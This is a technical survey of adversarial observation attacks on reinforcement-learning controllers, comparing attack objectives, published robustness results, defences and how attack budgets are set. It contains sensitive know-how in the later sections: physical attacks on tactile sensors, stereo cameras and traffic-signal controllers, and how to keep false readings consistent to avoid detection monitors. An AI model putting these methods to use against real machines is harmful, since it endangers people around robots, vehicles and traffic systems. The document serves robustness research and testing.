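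Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, question whether noise can reveal the weakness in practice. They attacked small networks that each sorted CIFAR-10 images into two classes, and found a successful perturbation for about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. Perturbations up to twice as long as the successful attack changed the output for 0.17% of the images, those up to five times as long for 2.6%, and those at ten times the length for 41%. For two large networks trained on ImageNet, the figures at ten times the length were only 1.4% and 2.5%. Training on noise barely reduced the networks' vulnerability to attack and made them much less accurate.

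The 41% is much higher than a flat boundary would allow. With 3,072 values per image, 2,000 random perturbations of up to ten times the shortest distance to a flat boundary would together have only a few chances in 100,000 of crossing it. Either the boundaries curve towards the images, or the attack overestimated the shortest distance because it searched along a single direction. Noise still revealed far less than the attack did.

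A measurable rate of noise failures implies that a small perturbation can succeed as an attack, but when an observation has many readings, a lack of noise failures does not rule out such an attack. Suppose 3,000 noisy copies of one observation all leave a linear controller's action unchanged. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is then below about 0.1% and the nearest error is at least 3.1σ away, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each reading. FGSM's perturbation has an ℓ2 length of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ for $d$ readings, so the test rules out successful attacks with ε below $3.1\sigma/\sqrt d$. That limit is 1.1σ for eight readings, 0.36σ for 75 and 0.07σ for 1,764. For a lander with eight readings, a thorough noise test or training on noise can therefore cover attacks of about the same size as the noise. A controller that works from images would need noise more than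 ten times as large as the attack, as in the Pong retraining.

This calculation requires the rate at which noise changes individual actions, which an ordinary noise test on a controller doesn't measure. An episode contains only one noisy copy of each observation, and the machine often recovers from an isolated mistake. A controller that takes the wrong action at 4% of steps may earn nearly its full return under noise, while an attack can force the same mistake at every step. Testers can measure the rate by saving observations from undisturbed episodes and running many noisy copies of each through the network.

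## What the attack maximises: changed actions or lost return

FGSM and PGD search within the budget for sensor readings that increase a quantity the attacker chooses. Attackers usually choose a measure of how much the current action changes, because they can compute it immediately from the network. But they usually want to lower the return of the whole episode, and a large change in action may not do that. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. Where many nearby positions lead to similar futures, the agent can still recover after an attacker removes nearly all the information from its readings, but on the bridge the same corruption makes crossing virtually impossible.

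In one experiment by Venkatesh and colleagues, the objective mattered far more than the search method. An agent moved in steps of 0.5 across a 5-by-5 square, looking for gold and avoiding bombs, while the attacker could shift its position readings by up to 0.25. Without an attack, the agent averaged 4.08 points. Ten-step PGD, set to lower the Q-value of the agent's preferred action, changed the chosen action in 28% of the visited states, but the agent still averaged 4.06. A cruder attack, which tried 32 false positions at each step and kept the one that led to the worst action for the true position, reduced the average to −20.75.

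The controller lost only 0.02 points when PGD changed 28% of its actions, which suggests that most of the changes were harmless, such as going up before going right on a route that needs both. Venkatesh and colleagues instead attributed PGD's weakness to how few actions it changed.

### Changing the action

For continuous actions, the standard attack on the current action is the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which maximises the squared change in the controller's mean action, weighted by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ.

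Zhang and colleagues proposed MAD, which needs only the controller, so that a test would not depend on the quality of any estimate of future reward. But MAD uses no information about the task, so a push towards the edge of the bridge and an equal push away from it get the same score. The weights in $\Sigma^{-1}$ reflect how much the controller varies each part of its action, which may have little to do with how much that part affects the return.

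### Lowering the estimated return

A critic supplies the missing information. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return that the controller can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Pattanaik and colleagues proposed an attack in 2018 that follows the critic's gradient. In the corrected form that Zhang and colleagues give, each step changes the false state $\hat s$ as follows:

$$\hat s^{\,k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{B(s)}\Bigl[\hat s^{\,k} - \eta\,\nabla_{\hat s^{\,k}}\, Q\bigl(s,\ \pi(\hat s^{\,k})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

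where η is the step size and Proj moves the result back inside the budget. The false state appears only inside the controller π, since it affects only the choice of action. The critic judges that action at the true state $s$, where the machine actually is.

The original version used $Q(\hat s^{\,k}, \pi(\hat s^{\,k}))$, with the false state in both places. That formula looks for a state that would be bad to be in, and reporting such a state can help the controller. Suppose a machine with tilt $s$ has a tilt of $2s + a$ one step later, and the controller chooses $a = -1.5$ times the tilt it reads. The critic's value is minus the square of the next tilt. With a true tilt of 0.10, the next tilt is 0.05. An attacker with a budget of 0.04 gets these results:

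| Attack | False reading | Action | Next tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Corrected gradient | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| Original gradient | 0.14 | −0.21 | −0.01 |

The original gradient raises the tilt reading, because a larger tilt is a worse state. The controller then corrects harder and leaves the machine more upright than it would be without an attack.

The same problem affects controllers trained with PPO, a common algorithm whose critic estimates only the value $V(s)$ of a state. Zhang and colleagues ran the critic attack on these controllers by minimising $V(\hat s)$, although they point out that this objective does not reflect the effect of a false reading. Low damage from that attack is therefore weak evidence that a controller is robust.

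Even with the right formula, the attack is only as good as the critic. A poorly trained critic gives useless directions, and one with sharp local dips leads the search to actions that fool the critic without harming the controller. Zhang and colleagues' Robust Sarsa attack therefore trains a new critic for the attack. Sarsa is a method that learns action values from the states, actions and rewards of a controller as it runs. The new critic minimises

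$$\sum_i \bigl[r_i + \gamma Q(s_i',a_i') - Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \bigl[Q(s_i,\hat a) - Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr]^2$$

The first sum makes the value of each action agree with the reward that followed it plus the discounted value of the next action. The second penalises a critic whose estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The attack then uses this critic in the corrected formula. The attacker no longer needs the critic from the controller's training, but needs recordings that include the rewards.

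### The best attack as a control problem

All these attacks choose each perturbation separately. Unlike MAD, a critic attack accounts for an action's later effects, but $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return if the controller runs undisturbed after that action. The attack therefore finds the false reading that would do the most harm if no others followed.

Suppose a robot walks beside a drop. At its normal position, one false reading makes it waste energy and lose 2 points. Another makes it step towards the edge, which loses only 1 point if the robot can then step back undisturbed. From there, another false reading sends it over the edge and loses 100 points. A critic attack always causes the 2-point loss. An attacker that plans ahead causes the step towards the edge and then the fall, for a total loss of 101 points.

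Planning of this kind is ordinary control, because an attacker facing a frozen controller has its own Markov decision process to solve. If the attacker reports the false state $\hat s$, the next state follows the probabilities

$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

The controller has become part of the machine's physics, and an optimal solution of this process is the worst possible attack within the budget.

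The critic attack is the first step towards that solution. At each state, it makes the change that would be best if the attacker did nothing afterwards. In reinforcement learning, this is a step of policy improvement from an attacker that does nothing, and a standard theorem guarantees that the result is at least as good for the attacker as doing nothing. A critic attack with an exact critic and an exact search can therefore never help the controller, but MAD has no such guarantee.

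Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a second network to choose perturbations that minimise the controller's return. At each step, this attacker receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, clipped to the budget. The controller acts on the perturbed observation, and the attacker receives the negative of the controller's reward. Training the attacker requires many episodes against the controller but no access to the controller's weights or gradients. They also trained the controller and the attacker in alternation, a defence called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries).

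The same paper shows that some of the weakness does not come from neural networks. A grid-world agent with an exactly computed optimal policy reached its goal reliably when undisturbed, but repeatedly hit a trap when an attacker could shift its reported position by one square.

The attack reduces to an ordinary control problem only if the controller responds to its current reading alone. If the controller has a memory, the attacker's state has to include that memory. On a 5-by-5 grid, Venkatesh and colleagues tested a controller that keeps a list of the positions consistent with its past readings. The controller averaged −159 points against learned attackers that observed only its true position, and −435 against attackers that also observed its list.

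### One budget, several scores

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared the objectives on a simulated one-legged hopper, two-legged walker and humanoid, all rewarded for moving forward. The controllers were trained with PPO and no defence, and the budgets applied to normalised readings. The scores are average returns over 50 episodes. The spread within each column is still instructive, though the results are now mainly of historical interest.

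| Attack | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Humanoid, ε = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Critic | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| Robust Sarsa and MAD combined | 734 | 927 | 884 |

On the walker, noise, the critic attack and MAD each reduced the return by at most 3%, while Robust Sarsa reduced it by 80% at the same budget. On the humanoid, MAD did nearly as much damage as Robust Sarsa, so how much damage a test with the simpler objective would miss depends on the task.

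The 2021 paper repeated the comparison with a learned attacker and two new tasks, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged "half-cheetah".

| Attack | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Ant, ε = 0.15 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 268 | 489 |
| Learned attacker | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |

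The learned attacker's scores are negative because it made the ant and the half-cheetah run backwards, whereas Robust Sarsa made them stop. Zhang and colleagues report the best of several settings for both attacks, which favours them slightly over MAD, but the gaps are far too large for that to explain.

The two tables should not be merged. MAD reduced the walker's return by 3% in the first and 36% in the second, and the walker's undisturbed score also differs between them. The ranking of MAD, Robust Sarsa and the learned attacker is more reliable than the size of any one gap.

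Every score under attack is an upper bound on worst-case performance. If $J(\nu)$ is the controller's expected return under attack ν, then

$$\min_{\nu'} J(\nu') \le J(\nu)$$

for every attack within the budget. The walker's MAD score of 4,469 shows, apart from sampling error, that its worst case is no better than 4,469. It does not show that the walker keeps 97% of its return under attack. More PGD steps or restarts improve the search for a large change of action, but they cannot correct an objective that leaves out the return. When a tester has run several attacks, the lowest score is the one to report.

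A learned attacker also gives only an upper bound, because its training can fail. Venkatesh and colleagues trained three attackers against standard Q-learning on their small grid. The controllers averaged −612 points under these attackers, with a standard deviation of 158 across the three attackers' averages. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, some attackers never ended an episode during training, so their reward was the same at every step and they had nothing to learn from. Rewarding the attacker for tilting the pole and moving the cart off centre gave it a signal earlier, but this reward is another stand-in for lost return.

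### From changed actions to lost value

Although changed actions are a poor guide to damage, the most successful early defence worked by limiting them. Its justification is Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which bounds the lost value. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is the largest possible shift in action probabilities multiplied by about 19,800 times the largest reward.

This multiplier is large because the theorem has to cover tasks in which one wrong action is irreversible. Suppose an agent earns +1 at each step while it stands on a ledge and −1 at each step forever after it falls. Without an attack, its discounted value is 100. An attack that gives it a 0.1% chance of stepping off at each step lowers the value to 81.8, a loss of 18.2, which is close to the 19.8 that the bound allows. For machines that usually recover from a wrong action, the bound greatly overstates the danger.

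The bound can certify a controller only if perturbations barely change its actions. Guaranteeing a loss of at most ten times the largest reward requires the action probabilities to shift by less than 0.0005. For a controller with a single normally distributed action, the inequality used in Zhang and colleagues' training method then limits the shift in the mean to about a thousandth of the action's standard deviation. This limit must hold at every state and for every allowed perturbation.

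As a guide to training, the theorem is much more useful, because it identifies a quantity that an engineer can reduce. Zhang and colleagues' state-adversarial regularisation adds this penalty to the PPO training loss:

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} \bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr)$$

Here μ is the controller's mean action, the sum runs over states visited in training, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. One version of the method, SA-PPO, replaces the inner maximum with a computable upper bound, so the penalty accounts for large changes of action that a search could miss. In the 2020 tests, SA-PPO raised the humanoid's lowest score under attack from 884 to 4,690, and the hopper's from 734 to 1,224.

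The penalty contains the exact expression that MAD maximises, so testing such a controller with MAD measures a quantity that training has already reduced. The defended hopper scored 3,704 without an attack and 3,443 under MAD, a loss of 7%, but Robust Sarsa cut its score to 1,236. The defended controller's actions could still change slightly, and a critic could be used to select the harmful changes.

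### Safety cost as the target

Return is itself a stand-in if the main concern is safety. A car can finish its route quickly and still hit something on the way. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied controllers that maximise reward while keeping an expected safety cost below a limit. They found that attacks designed to lower reward did not always make these controllers unsafe, and proposed two others. With $Q_c$ for a critic that predicts safety cost and $Q_r$ for one that predicts reward, the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks are

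$$\hat s_{\mathrm{MC}} = \arg\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\bigl[Q_c(s,a)\bigr], \qquad \hat s_{\mathrm{MR}} = \arg\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\bigl[Q_r(s,a)\bigr]$$

An attacker can make a controller unsafe by raising its reward. Suppose the controller earns the most reward possible within the safety limit. Any behaviour that earns more must break the limit, so false readings that raise this controller's reward also make it unsafe. Monitoring the reward would not reveal the attack. The proof applies only to an optimal controller. A real one may earn more under attack because the false readings happen to correct one of its faults.

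Liu and colleagues also bound the extra cost from perturbing a single state. If the action probabilities shift by at most $L$ per unit of perturbation, the increase is at most

$$2L\varepsilon\left(p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)C_m$$

where $C_m$ is the largest cost at one step and $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. They conclude from $p_s$ that a safe controller should keep its distance from unsafe states. That is sensible advice, but this bound gives it little support. At γ = 0.99 the second term in the brackets is 99, so raising $p_s$ from 0 to 1 increases the bound by only about 1%.

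More recent work has extended these objectives to new settings. Fan and colleagues attacked safety on a physical robot using recordings instead of the controller's own critic. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* covers teams in which the attacker can alter the readings of only some members. The other members may compensate, so the paper's MinMax attack plans for their best response:

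$$\max_{a_M}\ \min_{v_U}\ Q\bigl(s,\ a_M,\ a_U + v_U\bigr)$$

Here $a_M$ contains the actions of the attacked members, $a_U$ the normal actions of the rest, and $v_U$ a limited correction by the rest. The critic $Q$ can predict either cost or reward. The attacker uses it to choose target actions, then runs a PGD-style search for readings that produce them. The search still works on actions, but the attacker has chosen those actions for their predicted effect on cost or reward.

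The table shows results for a simulated robot hand that six networks control jointly. Three of the networks are under attack at ε = 0.06. MAPPO-Lag and MACPO are algorithms for training safe teams.

| Attack | MAPPO-Lag reward | MAPPO-Lag safety cost | MACPO reward | MACPO safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 618.7 | 0.0 | 526.3 | 66.1 |
| Random noise | 597.4 | 0.0 | 497.4 | 128.8 |
| MAD | 614.7 | 0.0 | 507.3 | 97.6 |
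| Maximum reward | 641.0 | 9.4 | 550.7 | 117.9 |
| Maximum cost | 623.5 | 18.6 | 528.0 | 122.6 |
| MinMax with reward critic | 653.1 | 12.9 | 567.2 | 122.5 |
| MinMax with cost critic | 626.6 | 21.4 | 537.6 | 129.8 |

A tester who used only noise and MAD on MAPPO-Lag would have recorded no safety cost. All four critic-based attacks caused some, and the reward never fell below its normal level. MinMax's advantage over the simpler maximum-cost attack (a cost of 21.4 compared with 18.6) is less certain, because both standard deviations are above 9.

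MACPO is a counterexample, because random noise raised its safety cost almost exactly as much as the best attack did, and more than MAD did. The attack's main advantage was that it was harder to notice, since noise lowered the reward by about 5% while MinMax raised it slightly.

### Steering the controller

An attacker may also want the controller to do something specific. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, whose work appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, give the example of slowing a self-driving car at a particular crossing to cause congestion. The car's own reward might hardly change. If $\pi_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ is the behaviour the attacker wants and $\pi\circ\nu$ is the controller's behaviour under attack ν, the objective is

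$$\min_\nu\ \mathcal D\bigl(\pi\circ\nu,\ \pi_{\mathrm{tgt}}\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal D$ measures the difference between two behaviours. This is again a control problem for the attacker. The reward comes from a network that learns to distinguish the controller's behaviour from demonstrations of the desired one, and the attacker earns more when the two look alike. The attacker doesn't need the controller's weights, and one version doesn't even observe its actions.

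Yamabe and colleagues tested the attack on simulated robot arms with a budget of 0.3 in standardised units. In one test, the arm had been trained to open a window, and the attacker tried to make it close the window instead. Under the learned attack, the window-opening controller earned 3,962 points for closing the window, compared with 4,543 for a controller trained to close it. Targeted PGD, which used the controller's weights to match the desired action separately at each step, reached 1,666, and random noise reached 947. They found that PGD often could not produce the desired action within the budget. A learned attacker can instead guide the arm towards states where the desired actions are easier to cause. Some behaviours were hard to cause with any method. For opening the window, no attack earned more than 566 of a possible 4,508 points.

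The defence results show why action differences remain useful. Each score in the table is the highest that any of six attacks achieved on the attacker's task, so lower is better for the defender.

| Training of the controller | Close window | Close drawer | Unlock door |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4,505 | 4,760 | 3,421 |
| ATLA | 4,270 | 4,858 | 3,277 |
| SA-PPO | 485 | 4 | 787 |
| SA-PPO with more weight on early steps | 482 | 4,860 | 691 |

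ATLA trains a controller against attackers that try to lower its return, and it gave little protection here. It did better on a few other tasks, such as pulling a handle, where it cut the attacker's score from 4,268 to 532. SA-PPO limits how much an attack can change the controller's actions. An observation attack can work only by changing actions, so preventing all large changes protects against attackers with very different aims, even though a large change does not reliably indicate damage.

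That protection comes with lower performance on the controllers' original tasks, where the version with more weight on early steps performed 28% better than SA-PPO on average. In the drawer test, this version raised the original-task score from 2,156 to 4,237 but lost all the protection that SA-PPO had provided.

### Attacks that leave part of the return

An attack for training needs a different objective from an attack for testing. If the training attack is too strong, the controller may never earn enough reward to learn. When Zhang and colleagues trained a hopper with the critic attack at half of the training steps, it scored 174 even without an attack, compared with 3,168 after normal training. In the 2021 tests, a hopper trained against critic attacks still scored 2,755 without an attack, but the strongest attack cut that to 291, less than half the undefended controller's 636.

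The reward-preserving method of 2026 fixes the harm and lets the size of the perturbation vary. Let $Q^{\mathrm{clean}}$ be the best achievable return without an attack, $Q^{\mathrm{worst}}$ the best achievable under the strongest allowed attack, and $Q^{\nu}$ the best achievable under attack ν. For a chosen fraction $f$, the attack must satisfy

$$Q^{\nu}(s,a) \ge Q^{\mathrm{worst}}(s,a) + f\,\bigl[Q^{\mathrm{clean}}(s,a) - Q^{\mathrm{worst}}(s,a)\bigr]$$

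If the best return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, $f = 0.3$ requires that a return of at least 44 still be achievable under the attack. That permits a large perturbation on open ground but only a small one on the bridge. In practice, a critic that takes the perturbation size as an extra input estimates the return still achievable at each size. Controllers trained with intermediate values of $f$ withstood a wider range of perturbation sizes than those trained at a fixed or randomly chosen size, and they kept their performance when undisturbed.

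## How attack budgets are chosen

To set an attack budget, a tester has to choose the norm, the units, how large a perturbation may be at one time step, and at how many steps the attacker may act. Papers usually report the budget as a single number, ε, which doesn't specify most of these choices.

### Published budgets

Zhang and colleagues chose the first four budgets in the table, for Atari games and tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, such as the hopper and the walker. Fan and colleagues chose the next two, for the driving simulation MetaDrive and their car and drone tasks. The map budgets come from *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*. The last row comes from *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026), in which an attacker reports nonexistent vehicles to a learned traffic-signal controller.

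| Task | Readings | Budget ε | Meaning of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | Pixels scaled to 0–1 | 1/255 | One brightness level in an 8-bit image |
| Walker, hopper, humanoid, ant | Normalised angles, speeds and similar readings | 0.05 to 0.2 | Fraction of a standard deviation |
| Inverted pendulum | Four normalised readings | 0.3 | Fraction of a standard deviation |
| Reacher, a two-joint arm | Eleven normalised readings | 1.5 | One and a half standard deviations |
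| MetaDrive | Raw simulator coordinates | 0.003 to 0.007 | Different for each reading |
| Simulated cars and drones | Raw simulator coordinates | 0.01 to 0.20 | Different for each reading |
| Path-finding | Map cells, 0 or 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 10% to 30% of the step from empty to occupied |
| Traffic signal | Queue length divided by 40 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | 4, 10 or 20 false vehicles per lane |

The Atari budget, 0.0039, falls inside the MetaDrive range, but the two are in different units and cannot be compared. Even in the same nominal units, budgets vary widely. The Reacher budget is 1.5 standard deviations, 30 times the walker's 0.05. If a reading follows a normal distribution, 4% of its values fall within 0.05 standard deviations of the mean, and 87% fall within 1.5. Starting from an average reading, the Reacher attacker can therefore show the controller most of the values that the arm normally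 produces.

Budgets that are equal in one norm can also differ in another. The hopper and the humanoid both have an ℓ∞ budget of 0.075, but the hopper has 11 readings and the humanoid has 376. A perturbation that shifts every reading by 0.075 has an ℓ2 length of 0.25 for the hopper and 1.45 for the humanoid.

Some units have no physical meaning. Nearly all the inputs to Fan and colleagues' wheeled robot were features a network extracted from camera images, and no one can translate a change of 0.1 in such a feature into a change in the room.

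### From normalised to physical units

A normalised budget converts easily if the paper gives the scale of each reading. With $s_i$ for the standard deviation of reading $i$, the largest physical change is

$$\Delta_i = \varepsilon s_i$$

The same ε can allow an unusually large error in one sensor and an ordinary one in another. At ε = 0.075, an attacker can shift a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.2 radians by up to 0.015 radians, a little under one degree. That is about five times the largest rounding error of an encoder with 1,000 positions per turn. The attacker can also shift a joint speed with a standard deviation of 4 radians per second by up to 0.3 radians per second, which is well within the range of noise that robotics researchers add to joint speeds in training.

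The conversion also works in reverse, from physical error to budget. If the encoder's error is at most 0.003 radians, its realistic budget is 0.003/0.2 = 0.015 standard deviations, a fifth of the published figure.

The standard deviations depend on the controller that produced the data. For controllers trained with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues computed them from undisturbed runs of the undefended controller. Suppose a defended controller moves more gently, so its joint speed has a standard deviation of 2 radians per second, compared with 4 for the undefended one. If a tester scales each controller's attack budget by that controller's own standard deviation, ε = 0.075 allows a change of 0.3 radians per second against the undefended controller but only 0.15 against the defended one. The defence would look better partly because it faced a weaker attack. Using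 the same standard deviations for both controllers avoids this.

Normalising also gives almost no budget to a reading that hardly varies in normal operation, even if its sensor is easy to corrupt.

### Readings with only two values

The path-finding maps contain only zeros and ones, but with ε = 0.2 an attacker can change a cell's value to 0.2 or 0.8 in the network's input. A faulty sensor cannot cause this, because the program that builds the map never writes either value. A real error, such as marking a wall where there is none, changes a cell by 1. Every budget below 1 excludes that error, and a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the whole map.

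*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* justifies its ℓ∞ budget as the standard model of small, bounded sensor errors. That would be reasonable for a raw sensor signal or a map that stores the probability of an obstacle in each cell, but it does not fit a map of zeros and ones. Rounding every cell to the nearest whole number before the map enters the network would remove any perturbation below 0.5 and leave correct maps unchanged. An intruder who could change the map after the rounding could write 1 as easily as 0.2.

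A budget that counts changed cells would be more realistic here. A map of 75 cells has 75 versions with one wrong cell and 2,775 with two, so a tester can try every one on a saved observation without using gradients.

### Visibility and sensor specifications

Limits based on visibility come from image classification, where researchers wanted perturbations that people would not notice. A budget of 1/255 is also the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store. A visibility limit is sensible for a camera feed that someone monitors, but most sensor readings, such as a robot's joint angles sampled 50 times a second, have no human observer. Visibility also depends on how the attacker delivers the perturbation, since a large error can go unnoticed if its source is out of sight.

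A budget based on a sensor's specification sets a limit in physical units, which an engineer can check against the real instrument. A test at that limit checks whether the controller can cope with the worst combination of errors that its own sensors might produce. However, many specifications give a standard deviation, which is not a hard limit. The test can also be much harsher than ordinary operation, because faults rarely push every reading to its limit in the most harmful direction at once. Finally, an attacker who can interfere with a sensor is not limited by its stated accuracy.

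### What an attacker can physically change

Saleh and colleagues based their attack budget on what the attacker can do. Their controller manages traffic in a simulation of a real intersection in Cologne. Every ten seconds it receives the queue length and the longest current wait for each of eight lanes, then chooses which directions get a green light. Vehicles report their presence by radio. The attacker controls the reports from one approach road, which has two of the eight lanes, and can add false vehicles but cannot remove real ones.

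The table shows the average waiting time with a budget of ten false vehicles per lane (ε = 0.25). The last two rows come from a separate set of runs, in which the undisturbed wait was 5.2 seconds.

| Attack | Knowledge of the controller | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.3 s |
| Random number of false vehicles | None | 9.8 s |
| PGD through a stand-in network | Recorded signals and the attacker's own queues | 15.4 s |
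| Maximum number of false vehicles at every step | None | 17.5 s |
| PGD, false vehicles on one approach only | Full | 17.0 s |
| PGD, any change to any reading | Full | 56.4 s |

The last two attacks used the same gradients and the same ε, so a plot labelled ε = 0.25 could show either of them. The unrestricted attack could also hide up to ten real vehicles in any lane and shift any reported wait by up to 50 seconds. It added 51 seconds to the average wait, compared with 12 for the restricted attack.

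When the attacker could only add vehicles, knowledge of the controller made little difference, because it was obvious which change would do harm. The controller gave the attacker's road more green time and left the other roads waiting.

These figures come from one intersection and from a controller that was more vulnerable than most. Across five controllers trained in the same way, the same budget raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. The budget of ten false vehicles per lane is also partly an assumption. Saleh and colleagues suppose that the attacker has either taken over a unit that reports for the whole road or created several false identities, and they do not claim that a single authenticated vehicle could pose as ten. The attack also had more effect in lighter traffic, multiplying the average wait by 3.7 when demand was 20% below normal and by 2.1 when it was 20% above.

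Attackers can also reach touch sensors. Some robot hands measure force with a magnet inside a soft pad. Pressing the pad moves the magnet, and chips underneath measure the change in its field. In *PhantomTac*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a magnetic tag about 0.5 mm thick that fits under a barcode sticker. When a robot grips the labelled object, the tag adds a false force to the reading. A false pressing force can make the hand crush the object, and a false sideways force can make the hand drop it.

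Manufacturers guard against stray magnetism by subtracting the readings of neighbouring chips, which removes any field nearly uniform across the sensor. A small magnet a few millimetres away produces a field that differs from chip to chip, so subtraction removes only part of it. The attack in *PhantomTac* succeeded more than 95% of the time when the grip was within 8 mm of the intended position. The attacker has to study the sensor model once in advance but does not need access to the robot.

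Stereo cameras estimate distance from disparity, the shift of an object between the left and right images. With $f$ for the focal length in pixels, $w$ for the distance between the cameras and $d$ for the disparity, the distance to the object is

$$Z = \frac{fw}{d}$$

If a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, a disparity of $d + s$ can match the two images about as well as $d$. With $fw = 120$ pixel-metres, a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. A pattern that repeats every 4 pixels can shift the matched disparity to 16 pixels, making the car appear 7.5 metres away. The disparity jumps by a whole period, so a range of small errors around the true distance describes the resulting error badly.

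Researchers exploited this weakness on a real vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, which made part of the car appear close enough to trigger a response such as braking. Fences and other regular patterns can cause the same kind of error without an attacker.

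Repetition alone does not always work. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a simple repeated patch 7 metres away produced a distance estimate of 7.1 metres, so the pattern needed optimising. It also dismisses noise over the entire image, the usual form of FGSM and PGD, as impractical in the real world. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes an optimised texture that covers an object and blends it into the background. In a complete driving system, such textures led to missed obstacles and faulty route planning.

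An attacker might also damage the camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work for modelling camera-side attacks as designed patterns in the image and ignoring how physical imperfections interact with the scene. If a scratch's effect changes with the view, no fixed perturbation describes it.

These physical attacks cause large errors in one kind of sensor rather than small changes to every reading. The errors often last as long as the object stays in view or in the robot's hand. A budget based on what an attacker can physically affect therefore needs a separate limit for each reading, set to zero for sensors the attacker cannot affect and perhaps to the full range for the others. Setting these limits requires studying each sensor, and a newly discovered attack can make them obsolete.

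### Staying undetected

An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to keep the false readings consistent with one another, which can be a tighter limit than ε. Suppose the attacker can shift a joint's angle reading by up to 0.015 radians in either direction and its speed reading by up to 0.3 radians per second. A steady speed error of 0.3 radians per second adds up to 0.03 radians in a tenth of a second. The attacker can falsify the change in angle by at most the same amount, by moving the angle error from 0.015 radians too low to 0.015 too high. If the speed error lasts any longer, the speed and angle readings no longer match, and a monitor that compares them can raise an alarm.

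Saleh and colleagues propose a similar check on how fast a reported queue can grow. A lane carries at most about one vehicle every two seconds, so about five could join a queue between two decisions. Ten new vehicles at once would look suspicious, but an attacker could reach the same total by adding a few at each decision.

Budgets based on detection are useful because they limit how an attack varies over time as well as its size. However, they apply only to machines that have the relevant monitor, and an attacker who needs just one crash may not care about an alarm that comes too late to prevent it.

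### Raising ε until the undefended controller fails

Many published budgets seem to have been chosen more simply, by raising ε until the undefended controller does badly. The table's budget for Reacher, a two-joint arm, is 30 times that for a walking robot, and a difference in sensor accuracy seems unlikely to explain the gap. But the strongest attack did serious damage at every MuJoCo budget in the table. It cut the return of undefended DDPG controllers from 1,000 to 92 on the pendulum, from 1,487 to 142 on the ant, and from −4.4 to −27.9 on Reacher.

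The practical reason for this method is that a defence has nothing to improve if the attack does not harm the undefended controller, so the test cannot show whether the defence works.

Testing each controller at its own failure point makes comparisons between tasks misleading. Suppose controller A loses 80% of its return at ε = 0.05 and controller B, on another task, loses 80% at ε = 0.5, both in standard deviations. The two look equally fragile at those budgets, although B tolerates errors ten times as large. A defence that reduces both losses to 20% also seems equally good in both tasks, even though it had to withstand much larger errors in B's. Averaging the two results hides this difference.

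The failure point also depends on the attack. On the pendulum at ε = 0.3, random noise, the critic attack and the maximal action difference attack left the undefended controller with its full 1,000 points. Of the attacks used on their own, only Robust Sarsa lowered the controller's score, to 92. A tester without Robust Sarsa would have kept raising ε and chosen a larger budget.

### Searching for the least noise that causes failure

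For small controllers with discrete actions, a tester can compute the failure point exactly. The method builds a tree of everything that could happen from one starting state. At each state, verification software finds the smallest perturbation that would make the network choose each of its other actions, and a simulator works out where that action leads. The noise level of a path is the largest perturbation along it. The search always extends the path with the lowest noise level, so the first path to reach a failure gives

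$$\varepsilon^* = \min_{\text{failing paths}}\ \max_t\ \|\delta_t\|_\infty$$

Apart from a small numerical tolerance, no sequence of smaller perturbations can cause a failure from that starting state within the time limit.

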